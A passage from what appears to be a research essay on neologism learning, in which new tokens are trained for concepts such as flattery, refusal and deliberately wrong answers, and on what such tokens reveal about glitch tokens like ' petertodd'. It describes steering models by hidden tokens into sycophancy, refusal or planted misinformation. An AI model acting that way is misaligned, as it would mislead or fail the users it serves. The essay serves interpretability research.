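The main experiment covered seven concepts: long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, frequent use of the word "like", flattery, refusal and wrong answers. For each concept, the researchers took 700 questions from a public collection and sampled three answers per question, which gave 2,100 examples. A stronger model wrote the chosen answers in response to an instruction such as "Be as concise as possible". The researchers left this instruction out of the training examples, so Gemma's training data never defined the concept.

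The loss compares the model with its state before training, p₀. For an answer y to a request x, let

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

This is positive if the new token has made the answer more likely. With y₊ as the chosen answer and y₋ as the rejected one, the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [r(y₊) − r(y₋)]) − log σ(β · r(y₊))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This follows the notation in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), which repeats the experiment on another model with β = 0.2. The first term rewards a preference for the chosen answer, and the second stops the model from getting that preference merely by making the rejected answer less likely. At the start both values of r are 0, so L = 1.39. If r rises to 5 for the chosen answer and falls to −5 for the rejected one, L drops to 0.44.

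### Putting the description in the token's place

The researchers then asked Gemma what each token meant. A fluent answer proves little, since GPT-J also gave fluent definitions of random vectors. So they tested each description by plug-in evaluation. They replaced the token in the prompt with the description and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. The score is the share of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers that the prompt closes:

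score = (x − usual) / (training − usual)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training answers for "~short" averaged 90. With "~short" in the prompt, answers to 100 new questions averaged 54 words, so the score is (787 − 54) / (787 − 90) = 105%.

They tested two kinds of description. One was a single synonym, as in "Give me a nonfunctional answer." For the other, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the token, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction.

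| Concept | Starting word | Token | Instruction | Synonyms Gemma gave | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | exact, precise, accurate | 58% |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, declaration, record | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | single | 103% | 32% | solitary, lone, isolated | 5% |
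| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unmatched, unrivaled, uncommon | 33% |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | small, tiny, little | 24% |

The instructions did nearly as well as the tokens, averaging 83% compared with 92%. Some of Gemma's own descriptions were also plainly right. It described answers given with the single-sentence token as complete, self-contained sentences, and those given with the wrong-answer token as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

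But the instructions may have worked partly because of Gemini. Every question to Gemma ended with a request that triggered the behaviour, such as "Give me a ~like answer", so the replies showed the behaviour as well as describing it. Gemma's replies about the "like" token were full of the word "like", but described a style that focuses on "individual elements". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the habit from the way the replies were written. The same could have happened with flattery. Gemma called the style "almost robotic" in one reply but praised the user's brilliance in others, and Gemini's instruction told the model to compliment the user. Testing only the sentences in which Gemma defines the token would show how much its descriptions contribute.

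The score of 127% for wrong answers shows another weakness of plug-in evaluation. The instruction told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, but the training answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. The test measured only how wrong an answer was, and a random string counts as wrong, so the instruction got full credit even though it probably produced quite different behaviour. An accurate description can also score badly. "Lengthy" is a good synonym for the long-answer token, but it closed only 13% of the gap. Plug-in evaluation therefore tests whether a description has a certain effect, and researchers still have to judge whether the description is true.

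### Traces of the starting word

Several of the odd synonyms make more sense given the starting words. The token for frequent "like" started as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". One reply also discussed "the concept of 'single'". The single-sentence token started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma once gave an example of an "accurate" answer "as you requested". In both cases, training had changed how the token affected the model's behavior, but the model's answers about the token's meaning partly described the starting vector.

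*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found the same behavior in a model that handles both images and text. When asked directly what a newly trained token meant, the model usually named the nearest ordinary token, which was typically the one the new token had started from.

The random starting vector of an accidental glitch token could affect a model's answers in the same way, as janus suspected for " SolidGoldMagikarp". Researchers can check for this with a purpose-made token by retraining it from several starting words and keeping only the parts of the description that recur. Doing the same for " petertodd" would require retraining GPT-3.

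### "Give me a lack answer"

When asked for ten synonyms for the single-sentence token, Gemma replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and suggested "no", "absence" and "lack". The researchers then tried the prompt "Give me a lack answer", and Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to a single sentence. Its tiramisu recipe was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

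Hewitt and colleagues call such a word a machine-only synonym because it affects the model as the token does, although people wouldn't consider it a synonym. Another example is "unrivaled", which closed 25% of the gap for flattery. Such words would make glitch tokens harder to interpret, since an answer that seems unrelated could still affect the model the same way the token does.

The evidence that "lack" is special is limited, though. "Text" closed 60% of the same gap, "citation" 14% and "record" none of it, and "text" doesn't mean anything like brevity. Even "accurate", the supposedly neutral starting word, cut Gemma's answers from 787 words to 597. Many words may shorten an answer when they appear in that unusual position. Testing a few hundred random nouns in the same sentence would show how often this happens and whether the effect of "lack" is unusually large.

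### Recognising a concept without describing it

A token can represent a concept that the model can't describe. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained tokens for undesirable behaviours, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, in three open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They also froze the rest of the model, but trained each token mainly on questions about the concept, such as whether an answer contained it or which of two answers contained more of it. The models answered new examples of these two questions correctly at least 93% of the time for nearly every token.

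They then asked each model for a one-word meaning or synonym of the extreme-sports token, 90 times in all.

| Model | Most frequent answers | Answers about danger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | imbalance (24), slight (6) | risky (4), careless (3), negligence (3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | understand (30), lied (19) | none |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | entity (20), object (16) | none among the most frequent |

The tokens had started as copies of "thing", and an untrained copy also made OLMo answer "object" and "entity". OLMo's description therefore reflects the starting word, even though the token had learned the concept. So a nonsensical answer to "What does this word mean?" is weak evidence that a model knows nothing about a glitch token. Asking the model to choose between two texts could reveal more. For example, a researcher could ask GPT-J whether a paragraph about Bitcoin or one about gardening is more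 closely related to " petertodd", varying the order of the paragraphs and using other rare tokens as controls.

What a model can do with a token also depends on the sentences the token appeared in during training. In a preliminary test with smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes found that tokens trained only on requests like "Give me a … answer" did not work as names for the concept in 11 of 12 cases. Accidental tokens mostly come from logs, code and lists, so a model may have learned to continue such text without being able to answer a question about a token in it.

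Park and colleagues found a different kind of failure in Mistral 7B. They trained one token for answers under 50 words and another, "~kidmode", for answers that a schoolchild could understand. Mistral gave sensible synonyms for both, including "brief" and "succinct" for the first and "childlike" and "simple" for the second. But it sometimes described "~kidmode" answers with invented words such as "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". The researchers think these were failed attempts to write the new token itself, which had never appeared in an answer during training. If so, the model could read the token but not produce it. They did not test this, but could do so by also training the token as an output.

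Even a model trained to put learned vectors into words captures only part of their effect. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to describe vectors that had been separately optimised as prompts for particular tasks. When they used the descriptions as prompts instead, these kept 32% of the vectors' performance on average.

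### A theme without the facts

*Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) is a useful comparison for " Leilan". Sastre and Rosá kept Llama 3.1 8B frozen except for the new tokens, training one on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. The model answered questions about the Eiffel Tower token correctly. Its answers about the invented tower had a coherent theme, a famous landmark in Uruguay, but often got names, dates and heights wrong. It wavered between Montevideo and Buenos Aires when asked to complete a sentence about the tower's location.

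This resembles what GPT-3 wrote about " Leilan", which it described as an ancient goddess whose city was sometimes Uruk and sometimes Tyre. One might expect a consistent theme with unreliable details when a vector points to a region of things the model already knows and the model fills in the rest. The Austral Tower experiment is qualitative, with only ten prompts per tower. The training text also put "Austral Tower" in brackets after the token, which probably made the theme easier to learn.

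A model can also lose the details of a fact later in training while keeping its general meaning. The models in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) learned a false count of 183 criminal charges, when the true number was 24. As training continued, replies giving 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong judgements about whether the count exceeded 50 or 100 rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Models that never saw the false text made 68 of these errors, so the text explains only some of them.

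### What changes when the whole model trains

A purpose-made token is trained on thousands of examples of a single concept, while an accidental token may have only a few examples, from texts on unrelated subjects. Averaging what the model learned from those texts could produce a vector that represents none of them well. The success rates from neologism learning are therefore closer to an upper limit for accidental tokens than to an estimate.

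Another difference is that in a frozen model, everything new has to fit into the token's vector. In ordinary training the layers change too, so they can learn to handle a particular vector in a special way. They also keep changing after a rare token's last occurrence, which may alter how the model processes a vector that has barely moved since.

An experiment by Africa and Holmes shows how large this effect can be. After training their tokens, they froze them and trained the model's layers on reckless answers with the token as the only instruction. They then measured how far the model's internal state for the token was from the nearest of its states for about 1,040 ordinary prompts, in units of the typical gap between neighbouring prompts. In OLMo this distance grew from 1.3 to 22.4, although the token's embedding was unchanged and still close to that of "thing". *Inoculation Midtraining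 with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which used a new token while training a whole model, also suggests that a later round of training tied the behaviour to the token. So a list of a token's nearest neighbours in embedding space, like the one Watkins used for " petertodd" in GPT-J, could miss much of what a model associates with the token.

### How often a model has to see something

Researchers can control how often an invented fact occurs in training and see when the model learns it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) trained small models on a billion tokens of text, mostly educational web pages, with biographies of 20,000 invented people mixed in. Each person had six facts, such as a birth city and an employer, and appeared 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 times. To test a fact, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the person and checked its prediction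 for the first token of the missing fact.

| Times the person appeared | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | Rarely any |
| About 10 | About 20% |
| About 100 | About 80% |

If recall rises steadily with the logarithm of the count between the last two rows, it reaches 50% at about √(10 × 100) ≈ 32 appearances. The numbers depend on the training method. The same models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances when their calculations used a less precise 4-bit number format.

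Other experiments show a similar gradual rise. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts up to 1,000 times each. Accuracy was at chance for facts that never occurred, then rose roughly with the logarithm of the count. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained existing models further and found that they never learned the new facts for some rarely seen names. But *How to inject knowledge efficiently?* (2025) reports that retention falls again beyond a critical number of repetitions.

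A model may need fewer examples to learn a vague association than a fact. In *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), strings of rare tokens were easier to memorise than other inserted strings, and the measured trace of such a string only doubled when it occurred 16 times instead of once. The test measured whether training left a trace, not whether the model could use it.

Gaber and colleagues also tested whether knowledge passes between different tokens for the same word. They duplicated the entire English vocabulary, so that each word had two separate tokens, and trained a model on text in both versions. Facts that appeared in only one version barely helped the model answer questions in the other. This supports the idea that GPT-3 could know about Peter Todd through ordinary tokens but have learned little about " petertodd". The real case is less extreme, because the words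 around " petertodd" have the same tokens as everywhere else, which gives the model a way to connect " petertodd" with Peter Todd.

None of these experiments seems to have given each invented name its own token, so we still don't know how many times a model must see a single new token to learn its meaning.

### Testing the archetype hypothesis on OLMo

Researchers could use these methods to test Watkins's idea that " petertodd" and " Leilan" lie near directions for archetypes. OLMo 2 is a suitable model because its weights and training text are public. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for continuing its training with inserted text, and *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes a public index that counts exact strings in its main training corpus. The counts are minimums because the index misses punctuation variants and doesn't cover the last stage of training. A failed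 query also looks like a count of zero, so an experimenter should search for a string known to be in the corpus at the same time.

The experiment could use 135 invented names that the index doesn't contain, each with its own new token and random starting vector. Sixty names would appear in mildly hostile arguments about software, and 60 in neutral discussions of the same length and subject. Each group would have 15 names that appear 4 times, 15 that appear 16 times, 15 that appear 64 times and 15 that appear 256 times. The last 15 names would never appear. The amount of text has to match because otherwise hostility and frequency would vary together. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly keeps the number of sentences about each invented person fixed while varying the sentences' content.

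None of the inserted text would mention devils, tyrants, gods or AI. After training, the model would continue neutral sentences, write stories about ducks and answer the question about Bible characters. Judges who don't know which name was in the prompt would count the villains.

| Explanation | Names from hostile arguments | Names from neutral discussions | Names that never appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
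| Archetype | Devils and tyrants, even in duck stories | Few villains | Villains only if the random vector happens to lie near the archetype |
| Memory of the text | Arguments and software | Software | The model's default |
| Suggestive prompt | Villains mainly in the Bible question | The same | The same |

A high count of villains for the first group would not be enough to show an archetype, because a generally negative association could also lead to Satan in a question about the Bible. Plug-in evaluation can help distinguish the two. If replacing the token with "an unpleasant programmer" produces just as many devils, an archetype isn't needed to explain the result. The experimenter could also use half of the names to calculate the average difference between the hostile and neutral tokens' vectors, then add it to the embeddings of ordinary names. If the archetype hypothesis is right, this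 should produce the villain more strongly than a direction calculated from pairs such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The experimenter should repeat this with the internal activations, because the layers may hold part of the association. Using kind texts instead of hostile ones would test the " Leilan" half of the hypothesis.

The number of names matters more than the number of completions per name. Watkins's 250 completions per question measured " petertodd" fairly precisely, but they are evidence about only one token. If the share of villains varies between names with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average over 15 names has a standard error of 15/√15 ≈ 3.9 points, and the difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 5.5 points. A difference of less than about 11 points could easily be due to chance.

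The experiment also needs a positive control. Before looking at the other results, the experimenter could use neologism learning to train one token on stories about a Shadow-like villain, then put it into the same prompts. If even that token rarely produced villains, a lack of villains from the other names would not be evidence against the hypothesis.
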